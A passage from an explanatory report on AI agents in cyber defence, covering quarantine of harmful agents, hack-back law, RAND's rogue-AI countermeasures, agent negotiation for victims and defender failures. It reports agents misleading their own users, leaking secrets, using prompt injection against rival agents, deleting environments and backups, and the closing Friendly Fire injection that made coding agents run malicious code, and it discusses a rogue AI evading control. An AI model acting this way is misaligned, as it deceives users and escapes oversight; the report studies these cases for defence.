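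Each of these actions may harm an innocent person. If a thief has stolen the key to a customer's model account, suspending the account also stops the customer's own work. Deleting the third party's program that the agents used as a base to attack Hugging Face would have harmed its owner and destroyed logs that later helped the investigators. A cloud company could instead save a copy of the machine as evidence, block the machine's outgoing connections and call the customer.

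Providers also have to judge requests to suspend an agent from people they may not know. A competitor could report a rival's shopping agent as malicious just before a sale. Suspending the agent before checking would let the false report succeed, but checking every report first would give real attackers more time. A short suspension with a quick appeal is a reasonable compromise, for the same reason that the hospital should pause its agent before it considers wiping the machine.

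### What quarantine misses

Quarantine works only on the copies a defender knows about. An agent that uses a hosted model is easy to copy, because this takes only its instructions, its notes, some ordinary software and a key to the model. To copy itself, an agent that runs its own open-weight model has to transfer many gigabytes and find a machine powerful enough to run the model, which is easier to notice.

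Finding every copy becomes much harder as the number of copies grows. A defender with a 95% chance of finding each copy has a 36% chance of finding all twenty. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If they had been on 700 separate machines, a defender with a 99% chance of finding each one would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of finding them all. One missed agent might have been able to make more.

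The calculation assumes that the defender has to find each copy separately, which isn't always true. All 700 agents depended on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could stop them all from one place, while Hugging Face could only drive them out of its own network. A defender should therefore look for something that all the copies need, such as one model account, one source of money or one server they use to exchange messages.

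Even if the defender finds every copy, the agent's past actions can still do harm. It may have changed a program, scheduled a payment, or hired someone who doesn't know their employer is an AI.

### Removing software from other people's machines

Governments sometimes remove malware from computers they don't own. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a spying program called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers. PlugX could delete itself on command, and French investigators had found a way to send that command. The FBI tested the command to confirm that it did nothing else, obtained court warrants, and arranged for internet providers to notify the owners. Investigators could delete PlugX without proving who wrote it, because they only had to recognise the program.

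Companies can also go to court instead of breaking into an attacker's systems. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) describes how Microsoft has used civil lawsuits since 2011 to dismantle botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one controller. Its 2013 action against a botnet called Citadel drew criticism for damage to innocent third parties. A judge can check the legal case beforehand but may not foresee every technical effect.

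A defensive program released without permission or testing can disrupt the networks it is meant to protect, as the Welchia worm did. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Someone then released Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw. According to InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, it deleted Blaster and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. But the traffic it created as it spread swamped company networks, and the security firm Symantec said it was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

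Welchia, a worm meant to remove the Blaster worm, did more damage than Blaster to the US Navy and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Navy escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised it. The software didn't recognise Welchia, which brought web services on 50,000 Navy computers to a near standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs also coped with Blaster, but its network then failed under the load from Welchia.

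Accounts differ on how badly the worm disrupted the Navy's network. Nextgov calls the incident the network's first serious shutdown. But IT World Canada reported that, according to a Navy spokeswoman, earlier statements about the network going offline were inaccurate and the worm had affected only the unclassified part. Nicholas Weaver (2003), a computer security researcher at Berkeley, wrote to a security mailing list that three-quarters of the network had reportedly been unusable. He thought this should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

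A modern defensive agent could avoid some of Welchia's mistakes. It could spread slowly, measure the traffic it caused and leave alone any machine that was working normally. But it would still lack information that only the owner has. The Navy had delayed Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused problems, and it was about to install this one after testing it. An outsider would have seen only thousands of unpatched machines. Officials at both organisations concluded that they should have patched faster, but that was a reason to change their own procedures rather than let an outsider patch their machines.

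### Firing back automatically

Deleting a program from its victims' computers is different from attacking the attacker. MonsterMind is the best-known plan to automate a counter-attack, but the evidence for it is thin. Edward Snowden, a former contractor who leaked documents from America's National Security Agency (NSA), described it in an interview published by Wired in August 2014. Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) quotes the Wired passage in which the writer James Bamford says the program would automate the search for the beginnings of a foreign cyberattack.

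Zetter (2014) explains in Wired that MonsterMind's algorithms would learn to tell normal traffic from malicious traffic, then block an attack instantly. The NSA could also use the system to strike back. Zetter warns that details were scant, and according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the NSA declined to comment on specifics. Snowden described MonsterMind as still in development, so his account doesn't establish that the NSA finished it or ever struck back automatically.

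His objection holds whether or not the program existed. Attackers often route their traffic through other countries. He said someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States would end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". Blocking the hospital's traffic by mistake would also do harm, but the defender could quickly undo the block. An attack on the hospital's computers might do lasting harm before anyone noticed the error, and could start a cycle of retaliation.

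Careful people also make such mistakes. Snowden said that in 2012 the NSA accidentally disabled a major Syrian internet router while trying to hack it, which severely disrupted internet access there for a time. This claim also rests on his word.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. Aspen Digital's *So you want to hack back* reports the prevailing view that the CFAA bans all private counter-attacks. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* recounts how concerns about attribution, foreign policy and legal immunity twice led Congress to decline to pass a bill that would have permitted some.

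Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that firms may lawfully monitor their own networks and block malicious traffic. Some decoys are harder to classify, such as a file with a beacon that reports the location of a stolen copy. In Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, the lawyer John Carlin says that beacons sit in a "grayer area", but that using one to cause damage would look more like a traditional hack-back.

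American policy became more permissive in 2026. A White House strategy of 6 March called for incentives for private firms to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. Google has set up a unit to disrupt criminal groups. But the criminal statute did not change, and IR Global notes that a strategy document does not amend it.

On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum that went further, directing the government to create a programme in which vetted private companies would hack foreign criminal networks under government control. ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational* reported that month that the programme had not publicly begun and that its central legal question remained unsettled. Graham, who writes the blog Cybersect, thinks the memorandum seems only to tell law-enforcement agencies to list things they might let companies do to speed up responses to hacks (The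 National, 2026).

Companies that join the federal program may still face lawsuits. The CFAA lets people sue if they suffer damage or loss from a violation, and the law firm Cooley says in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) that it is unclear whether they could still sue a participating company. Cooley also notes that the memorandum requires reporting on scenarios as serious as an armed attack under international law.

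Some members of Congress want to revive letters of marque, which once authorised private ships to capture enemy vessels. *Modern-day privateers* (Combs, 2026) describes a 2025 bill by Representative David Schweikert that would authorise action against foreign scam compounds, many of them in South-east Asia. Senator Mike Lee has since proposed a bill that would let "cyber privateers" keep a percentage of what they seize. Lee's bill went to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*.

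Lee's bill would forbid operations against American citizens and organisations. That protects many third parties, but it would also bar a privateer from acting against a hijacked American computer that a foreign attacker is working through. The reward also creates a bad incentive, because a privateer who is unsure whether an account belongs to a thief would earn nothing by leaving it alone.

In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that one has no authority to do so. A more serious offence covers unauthorised acts that are meant to impair a computer or recklessly risk doing so. Good intentions are not a defence, so Welchia's author could have been guilty of the first offence for every British machine the worm entered. Police and intelligence agencies can obtain warrants to interfere with equipment under the Investigatory Powers Act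 2016, but private victims can't. Debate about reform has centred on protecting researchers who look for security flaws, not firms that strike back. A company vetted and approved in the United States could still commit an offence under British law if it entered a computer in Manchester without permission.

### Hunting a rogue AI across the internet

All these rules assume a working government and an attack that it can survive. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers a much worse case, in which an AI system outside human control has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. The paper looks only at responses that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. The three options are setting off nuclear explosions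 in space to knock out electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing AI tools against the rogue AI.

One such tool is "digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up computing power, so that the rogue AI had less of it. They would have to:

- break into computers and stay there;
- change themselves to suit new machines and to survive the rogue AI's attempts to delete them;
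- ideally, contain a kill switch for use after the crisis.

Vermeer treats the kill switch for digital vermin as optional because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Digital vermin would deliberately use up computing resources, as Welchia did by accident. On a hospital's server, they couldn't easily deprive a rogue AI of those resources without also depriving the hospital's own software.

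The other tool, "hunter/killer AI", would search for the rogue AI and delete it. It would also have to break into machines and stay there, defeat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control or reliably share human aims. Vermeer suspects the last two requirements may be incompatible.

If the rogue AI reaches 100 new machines a minute and a person can approve one raid a minute, the defensive AI falls 99 machines further behind every minute. The defensive AI's operators could approve all raids in advance, but they would then have released an agent that enters computers on its own judgment and resists removal, which is much of what made the rogue AI dangerous. A second AI could enforce limits on the defensive AI, but those limits might make it too weak to stop the rogue AI.

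The conflict is plausible, but Vermeer doesn't show that it is unavoidable. Operators could let the hunter act freely within fixed bounds, for example by having it expire after a day. Such bounds help people keep control without approving each step, but a rogue AI that discovers a bound also learns where or when it is safe. It could, for example, try to hide until the day is over.

The hunter might have an important advantage in computing power. The rogue AI would probably have to steal it from scattered, defended machines, while its opponents could give the hunter whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the limits on the hunter, provided that more computing power means more ability. But harmful agents don't always have to steal computing power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models hosted by OpenAI, which has far more computing power than Hugging Face. OpenAI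 could stop them itself, so nobody needed a hunter.

Vermeer describes both tools as narrow AI with little or no agency, which is hard to reconcile with programs that spread, adapt and fight. He considers them more likely to work than the other two options but still highly speculative, and concludes that no existing technical tool is likely to stop such an AI reliably. He therefore recommends that governments plan with partners before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his pessimism doesn't apply to an agent whose location is known.

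### Do lawful defenders lose to lawless attackers?

Some people who worry about rogue AI argue that the law gives attackers the advantage. A harmful agent can break into servers, steal money to rent more and blackmail people into helping it, while a lawful defender can do none of this. Police have wider powers, but usually only within their own country and only when they suspect a crime. If an agent did nothing illegal until it was too strong to stop, police could not act in time. If being free to break the law helps the attacker more than the defender's own advantages help the defender, the attacker will beat an equally capable defender.

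The argument doesn't establish how much of an advantage that freedom gives. Crime also has disadvantages for the criminal. A thief's agent has to hide, and it can lose a stolen machine whenever the owner notices. A defender can hire staff, buy computing power openly, warn the public and ask owners for access, so it doesn't have to break into a machine if the owner agrees.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that defenders sometimes have bigger problems than a lack of permission to counter-attack. A legal right to do so would have helped the company little during the break-in, because it didn't know who was attacking it and the agents' outside base belonged to a third party. Identifying the attacker was also a central problem in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

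When permission is the obstacle, a government can grant it in advance. Stener proposes that contractors with security clearances carry out counter-attacks under a CFAA exception for authorised law-enforcement and intelligence work. Advance approval works best for a narrow, tested action, such as sending a known program the command to delete itself. It works less well against an agent that keeps changing, because permission broad enough to cover whatever the agent does next gives the judge or official little to check.

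Cooperation among providers would make many counter-attacks unnecessary. Cloud companies, model providers and banks could agree in advance what evidence justifies an immediate suspension, who is on call at night, and how a wrongly suspended customer gets service back. A host could then cut off an agent within minutes, without anyone having to break into a system. OpenAI and Hugging Face took days to realise that their two incidents were the same one, which suggests they had no such arrangement.

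Neither approach reaches an agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's hardware in a country that ignores foreign requests. A defender who stays within the law is at a disadvantage there, but a private counter-attack might not do much better, because copies of the agent elsewhere could survive it and a mistake could damage an innocent party's machine abroad. Defenders can still block the agent's traffic, refuse its payments and close its accounts with every provider that will cooperate. These measures would not shut the agent down, but they would reduce the number of people it could steal from.

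## Can an AI agent negotiate for a victim?

A defender that can't shut down a harmful agent may still be able to talk to it or to the people behind it. Many victims need more ordinary help, such as getting money back from a shop or a bank. An agent could do four jobs for victims, and each needs its own instructions.

| Job | What the agent may offer | What it must not reveal | Whom the result binds |
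|---|---|---|---|
| Disputing a charge or contract | To return the goods, accept part of the money or drop the complaint | The smallest refund its user would accept | The user and the company, once they settle |
| Bargaining with a seller's agent | A price within the user's limit, or quick payment | The limit, and how badly the user wants the item | The user and the seller |
| Keeping a fraudster occupied | Only its time and invented details | Any real person's data, and that it is software | Nobody, since neither side means to keep a bargain |
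| Dealing with an extortionist | Talk, and money only if the victim approves it | The victim's savings, insurance and backups | In practice only the victim, who can't make the attacker keep a promise |

An agent keeps a fraudster occupied by lying, which is a good reason not to use the same agent for honest disputes.

Companies already sell agents for the first job. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) mentions one from Pine AI, Li's employer, that disputes bills and cancels subscriptions by phone. Large firms, including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, also use agents to negotiate with suppliers (MIT Sloan, 2026). Most of the experiments concern buying and selling, so they are only indirect evidence about victims.

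### Does the side with the weaker model lose?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products, from electronics to houses. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five different budgets and up to 30 rounds. Weak models that bought from a strong one, DeepSeek-R1, paid 1 to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from itself. Weak models that sold to DeepSeek-R1 got 7 to 14% less. The seller's profit falls by a much larger percentage than the price. If a car cost the dealer $17,000 and should sell for $20,000, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $3,000 to $200. The comparison covers only 39 deals that every pairing completed, and the weak models included GPT-3.5, which was already old.

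Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with people's own belongings. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each, and its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained without consulting them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Only one was real, and in it the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

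The employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be due to chance, though a sample this small could also hide a real preference. These employees could at least compare several outcomes, whereas a victim who gets a poor settlement sees only that one.

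However, a more capable model isn't always the better bargainer. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, the middle tier in 0.6% and the top tier never. But which model got the larger share of the gains depended more on which company had made it than on how capable it was. Alibaba's top model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other companies' models. A victim therefore can't just choose the model with the best test scores.

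### How much do the instructions matter?

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices, but *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) found that instructions mattered a great deal. In its competition, 253 people wrote instructions for agents running on the same model, and the agents held about 120,000 negotiations. A later version had 286 entrants and 182,812 negotiations, according to Liang and Xu. Friendly agents reached more deals, but dominant agents got more out of each deal they made. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* summarises a study by Imas and colleagues (2025) in which results varied more when people wrote instructions for agents than when they bargained themselves.

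The two findings may be consistent, because tone is only a small part of good instructions. The overall winner of the competition told its agent to prepare before it said anything, by ranking its goals, setting a walk-away price, and working out what the other side probably wanted. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still claimed more value than 93% of its rivals. Few people who have just lost money will write instructions like that, so the operator should supply them.

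### How do agents get talked out of money?

Some agents reveal too much. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, sellers often asked early on how much the buyer could spend. Many buying agents answered despite instructions to avoid it, and some then paid more than the list price. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases.

Other agents fall for tricks. The agent that claimed the most value in the competition used a prompt injection to make its opponents disclose their bargaining positions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated at Microsoft, with agents for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but with some weaker models the prompt injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest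 business.

Even the strong models in that market had a costly habit of taking the first offer, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Similarly, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use that knowledge, so the opening offers largely determined the result. If agents behave the same way in disputes, a company could open with a $20 voucher and pay little more.

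Ordinary code can stop an agent from exceeding its limit, as it does in the payment schemes, but it can't make the agent bargain well within that limit. If a customer would accept $900 and the agent settles for that when it could have got $1,200, the customer loses $300 even though the agent broke no rule.

### Whose side is the agent on?

Developers train models to be helpful to whoever is talking to them, which is a weakness in a negotiator. In Li and Shi's example, a woman is selling a car for $15,000 and tells her agent to keep secret that she would take $12,000. The buyer asks for her lowest price, and the agent tells him. He then offers $11,500 in cash, and the agent accepts and adds that she seems eager to sell.

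Li and Shi tested 13 models on cases like this one. Nine failed their user in fewer than 20% of runs. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused harmless requests from the user herself, such as summarising her own notes. Better instructions and extra training reduced either leaks or refusals only by increasing the other. Two newer tests come closer to a victim's situation. *Loyal Agents* (2026) includes cases about seeking redress among its 10,298 samples, and *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) examines personal agents that bargain under pressure from institutions.

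Keeping the user involved improves an agent's results, but the agent can mislead the user. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 11,200 negotiations with simulated users. Agents that could consult a user earned 13.7% more on average, and about half of that gain came from a conversation at the start. A user who only replied "I'll leave it to you" added nothing. In 14.3% of negotiations, the agent misled or pressured its user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real one was $48. The user's approval is therefore a weak safeguard unless the user sees the other side's message word for word.

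People do want that control. In an experiment with 243 participants, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that 44% preferred an AI adviser and only 19% preferred an agent that acted for them. Yet groups' total gains rose significantly only when such an agent was available, because people often changed or ignored the adviser's good suggestions. This finding supports delegation less than it seems to, because a victim who disputes a false charge wants her money back from the company and doesn't care about total gains.

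The agent's supplier may also have divided interests. If one company supplies both a bank's complaints agent and the customer's assistant, it may store both sides' instructions, including the smallest refund the customer would accept. It may also earn far more from the bank than from her. Even an honest supplier's model may favour one side. When Liang and Xu had models bargain against copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's.

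A human agent may not secretly act for both sides of a deal, and generally needs both sides' informed consent to do so openly. Software owes no such duty because it isn't a legal person, so the customer depends on what the supplier has promised her. The supplier could agree to keep the two sides' records separate and to disclose what the bank pays it. An outside tester could run the same dispute many times with the models swapped, to see whether one side does worse than it should.

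### Who bears the cost of a mistaken concession?

Suppose the customer tells her agent to recover $1,200 and accept no less than $900, and it settles for $120. If a human representative had done this, the company could usually hold her to the settlement despite her private instruction, as long as her own words or conduct had led the company to believe he could settle. Lawyers call this apparent authority. She could then sue him for ignoring her instruction. When the agent is software, courts are likely to treat the settlement as her own act. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. She can't sue the software, but she may have a claim against its supplier, unless the supplier's terms exclude one.

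She has a better chance if the company knew that the $120 was a mistake, because courts can sometimes set aside a contract when one side knew of the other's error. This rule is hard to apply when both sides are programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the software, found no knowledge of a mistake, and held the exchange liable for reversing the trades. That test is even harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its offers in advance.

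Companies may also have to pay for their own software's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about claiming a discount.

The customer's agent can avoid much of this trouble by stating at the start that no settlement counts until she confirms it. The signed permissions used in payments could also prove what the agent may agree to. But if the permission shows a minimum of $900, the company will know exactly how little it needs to offer.

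### Does it help to keep a fraudster talking?

The best-known agent of this kind is Daisy, which the British phone company O2 introduced in November 2024. It answers scam calls in the voice of a chatty grandmother, and O2 said it had kept fraudsters on the line for up to 40 minutes. A long call shows that the voice is convincing, but not that anyone lost less money, because the caller might not have reached a real victim in that time anyway.

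Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025) provide better evidence in *Send to which account?*. Over five months, their system started more than 2,600 exchanges with real scammers, just under half of whom answered the first message. The researchers report that the system obtained information such as bank account details at a rate of about 32%. Human operators accepted about 70% of the replies it drafted, so it wasn't yet ready to work alone.

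Getting a fraudster's account details is probably more useful than wasting the fraudster's time. A 40-minute conversation with Daisy takes up a human fraudster's working time, but a fraudster's agent uses only a little computing power and can hold thousands of other conversations meanwhile. An account number lets a bank look for other victims and stop further payments, whether a person or an agent gave it away. But the bank has to check the number first, because a fraudster who suspects a trap can give an innocent person's account.

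### Should a defender pay a ransom?

Suppose an attacker locks an architecture firm's files and demands $150,000. Restoring them from backups would cost $300,000 in work and lost business. If the firm pays, there is an 80% chance that the attacker supplies a working key, in which case cleanup costs $60,000. Without a working key, the firm loses the ransom and must still restore everything. Paying costs $258,000 on average ($150,000 + 0.8 × $60,000 + 0.2 × $300,000), which looks $42,000 cheaper than refusing.

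But a firm that pays once may attract more demands. Suppose the chance of another attack within a year is 10% if it refuses and 40% if it pays, and that another attack would also cost $300,000. The extra 30 percentage points add $90,000 to the expected cost of paying, so the firm should refuse, which would save it $48,000 on average.

In general, let *R* be the cost of recovering without the key, *K* the cost with it, *q* the chance that the key works, *d* the increase in the chance of another attack, and *L* the cost of that attack. Paying a ransom *D* is cheaper for the victim only if:

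*D* < *q*(*R* − *K*) − *dL*

The firm's limit is therefore $102,000. If it had no backups and recovery would cost $900,000, the limit would rise to $582,000, assuming it set up backups before any second attack. Paying $150,000 would then save the firm $432,000, which it would lose if its agent had no power to pay and no person stepped in. These figures are invented, and a real victim would have to guess most of them. The formula covers only locked files. If the attacker threatens to publish stolen files, paying buys much less, because he can keep a copy and demand payment again.

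The defender should hide the limit but may not be able to. An attacker whose agent has read the firm's files may know about the missing backups and the insurance policy. If many firms use the same defensive agent, an attacker can also rent a copy and practise against it to learn how it makes concessions.

An agent that always refuses to pay would avoid this problem, and might deter attacks if enough victims used it. Suppose an attempted attack costs $1,000 and one in 50 succeeds. If every victim pays $150,000, an attempt brings in $3,000 on average. If half refuse, it still brings in $1,500, so attacks continue. They become unprofitable only when more than two-thirds refuse. Each firm would like the others to refuse, but a firm without backups has $432,000 at stake and therefore a strong reason to override its agent. A law against paying would make refusal more believable, but it would hurt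 firms without backups. American sanctions law already prohibits payments to some groups, and a victim can be liable even if it didn't know whom it paid.

The experiments also give a reason not to let an agent decide whether to pay. They mostly reward agents for making deals, and those Liang and Xu tested reached agreement 98.9% of the time. Agreeing so readily is dangerous with an extortionist, even if it is useful with a supplier. It is safer for the agent to ask for proof that the attacker can unlock a file, and to stall while staff try to restore the rest. A person controls the money and decides whether to pay once the firm knows what it can recover from backups.

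## Who is harmed when a defender errs or is deceived?

A bad settlement mostly hurts the victim who sent the agent to negotiate, but a defender's other mistakes can hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Suppose a bakery takes orders through a website whose hosting company uses a defensive agent. The agent might mistake a rush of Christmas orders for an attack and block them. It might correctly detect an attack on another site but install a faulty fix that crashes the server both sites share. Or an attacker might plant false evidence that tricks the agent into shutting down the bakery's site.

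These errors need different remedies. Better detection would help with the Christmas rush but not the faulty fix, and testing every fix would do nothing about planted evidence.

The defender's privileges determine how much damage any of these errors can do. The bakery loses some orders if the defender can only slow its traffic, but it may close if the defender can delete the site and its backups. Wide deployment multiplies the damage, because the same faulty fix can reach 10,000 servers within minutes, and an attacker who has deceived the defender on one server can try the same trick on the rest. Operators can't simply remove the privileges, though, because security software needs access to the core of an operating system to remove malware that hides there.

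### Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains

No-IP gives a fixed name to computers whose internet addresses keep changing, so that people can reach a home server or a security camera. Criminals also used the service to control infected computers. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports Microsoft's claim that they had used it to infect and steal data from more than 7.4 million Windows users. On 30 June 2014, Microsoft took control of 23 of No-IP's domains under a court order it had obtained without No-IP's knowledge. Microsoft was supposed to block the malicious names and let all other traffic through.

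Krebs on Security (2014) reported that Microsoft's list had more than 18,400 names, of which No-IP could find only a little over 2,000 still active. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) gives the list's total as 22,000. The seized domains held nearly five million names, so there were over 200 harmless names for each one Microsoft considered malicious.

Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the traffic. No-IP says nearly all the names stopped working and 1.8 million customers' sites and devices became unreachable. Those figures come from the company that was harmed, but Lemos also reports technical problems after the seizure and says the last users waited nearly a week to get back online. One customer wrote below No-IP's account that he had lost the cameras he used to check on his frail mother. Another said callers couldn't reach his small company's phone system.

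No-IP argues that a quick email would have been enough for it to remove the malicious names. Microsoft may have feared that a warning would give the criminals time to move, but it could still have started with one domain instead of taking over all 23 before showing that its filter could handle the load. The harm came mainly from the filter's failure, so a more accurate list of criminals would have prevented little of it.

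### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a routine update to its detection rules, and computers that received it crashed, restarted and crashed again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million devices were affected. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but hospitals and airlines were among their users.

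The update used a type of rule that CrowdStrike had introduced in February to detect new attack techniques. The Hacker News (2024) reports that this type passed a stress test in March and that CrowdStrike released four rules based on it by late April. CrowdStrike released two more in July. One of them relied on a 21st input, which none of the first four had used, so their successful release had not tested it. The software on customers' machines supplied only 20 inputs. CrowdStrike's checks missed the mismatch, as The Hacker News later reported.

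CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Many machines crashed before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online ten days later.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the 8.5 million devices it crashed and waited an hour, it might have crashed only about 85,000. The other 99% would have waited an extra hour for protection against a new kind of attack. That delay is usually worth accepting, but it leaves machines exposed if attackers are already using the technique.

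Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Its chief executive traced it to a database change that doubled the size of a file used to detect bots (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The larger file spread to every machine in the network and crashed the software that routes traffic. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Some customers' sites stayed up, but the system gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked low scores also turned people away. Staff at first suspected a huge attack, partly because good and bad versions of the file kept replacing each other. Less than three weeks later, a change meant to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw disrupted the network again for about 25 minutes (Computer Weekly, *Cloudflare fixes second outage in a month*).

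AI defenders need the precautions that would have limited these failures: gradual releases, a quick way to restore the previous version, and a way to repair a machine that no longer responds. Other lessons apply less well. CrowdStrike's error visibly crashed machines in the same way everywhere, while an AI defender's bad judgement may affect only a few customers, and its operator may mistake a wrongly blocked customer for a thwarted attacker. CrowdStrike could add a test for the missing input, but nobody can test a language model on everything it might read. An attacker might also persuade an AI defender to help him, whereas he could only tamper with a file of detection rules.

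### What have AI defenders got wrong so far?

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 contain few clear cases of a defensive agent harming an outsider through its own judgement. This is weak evidence that such agents are safe, because most operators still require human approval for serious actions, the people a defender wrongly blocks often don't know why, and operators have little reason to publicise such mistakes.

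There is more evidence of harm when people rush to act on an AI system's findings. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, several large American banks, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and an internal communications system at the NSA. AI tools had been finding software flaws faster than organisations could test the patches. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the bank and NSA outages to botched patches (Forlini, *'A failure of implementation'*, 2026). Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier (The Business Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026).

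Patches probably don't explain all the outages. Inc. Russia reports that no affected organisation had publicly and directly blamed patches, and that the Cloud Security Alliance found no public proof that patches for AI-found flaws had caused every failure. The FAA blamed a router fault during an upgrade. Microsoft blamed an old defect, which IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* describes as part of a fix the company had begun installing that summer. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, saw no sign that the outages were related. Warner's explanation is most credible for the banks and the NSA, because Forlini cites a report that both had told Congress the same thing.

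Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that an AI system may find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. The person who approves the patch then "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Installing every patch at once also creates many risks for little benefit. According to The Business Times, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, or 1.4%. That share would probably be higher if nobody had patched anything, and no one knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose. Still, the low share is a reason to patch the most exposed systems first and test the other patches properly.

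Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* similarly treats the disruption as a downside of closing dangerous holes. The comparison fits what happened in October 2026, when AI tools found a serious flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and some organisations deliberately took their sites offline until they could fix it. It fits a botched patch less well, because nobody chooses the resulting outage or warns the people who will need an alternative.

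Two accidents show the damage AI agents with broad privileges can do, although neither agent was a defender. In December 2025 an Amazon coding agent reportedly decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools*, insiders said Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as staff but didn't go through the usual approval. Amazon blamed wrongly set permissions and called it "user error, not AI error". ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning* describes how another agent took nine seconds to delete the database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental firms. A defender with the same access could do the same damage while trying to remove an intruder.

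### Turning a defender against its user

An attacker can take over an AI defender by giving it something to inspect. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, showed this in a test of an attack they called Friendly Fire. They had coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check open-source software for security problems. The software contained a prompt injection, which led the agents to run a malicious program on the user's machine.

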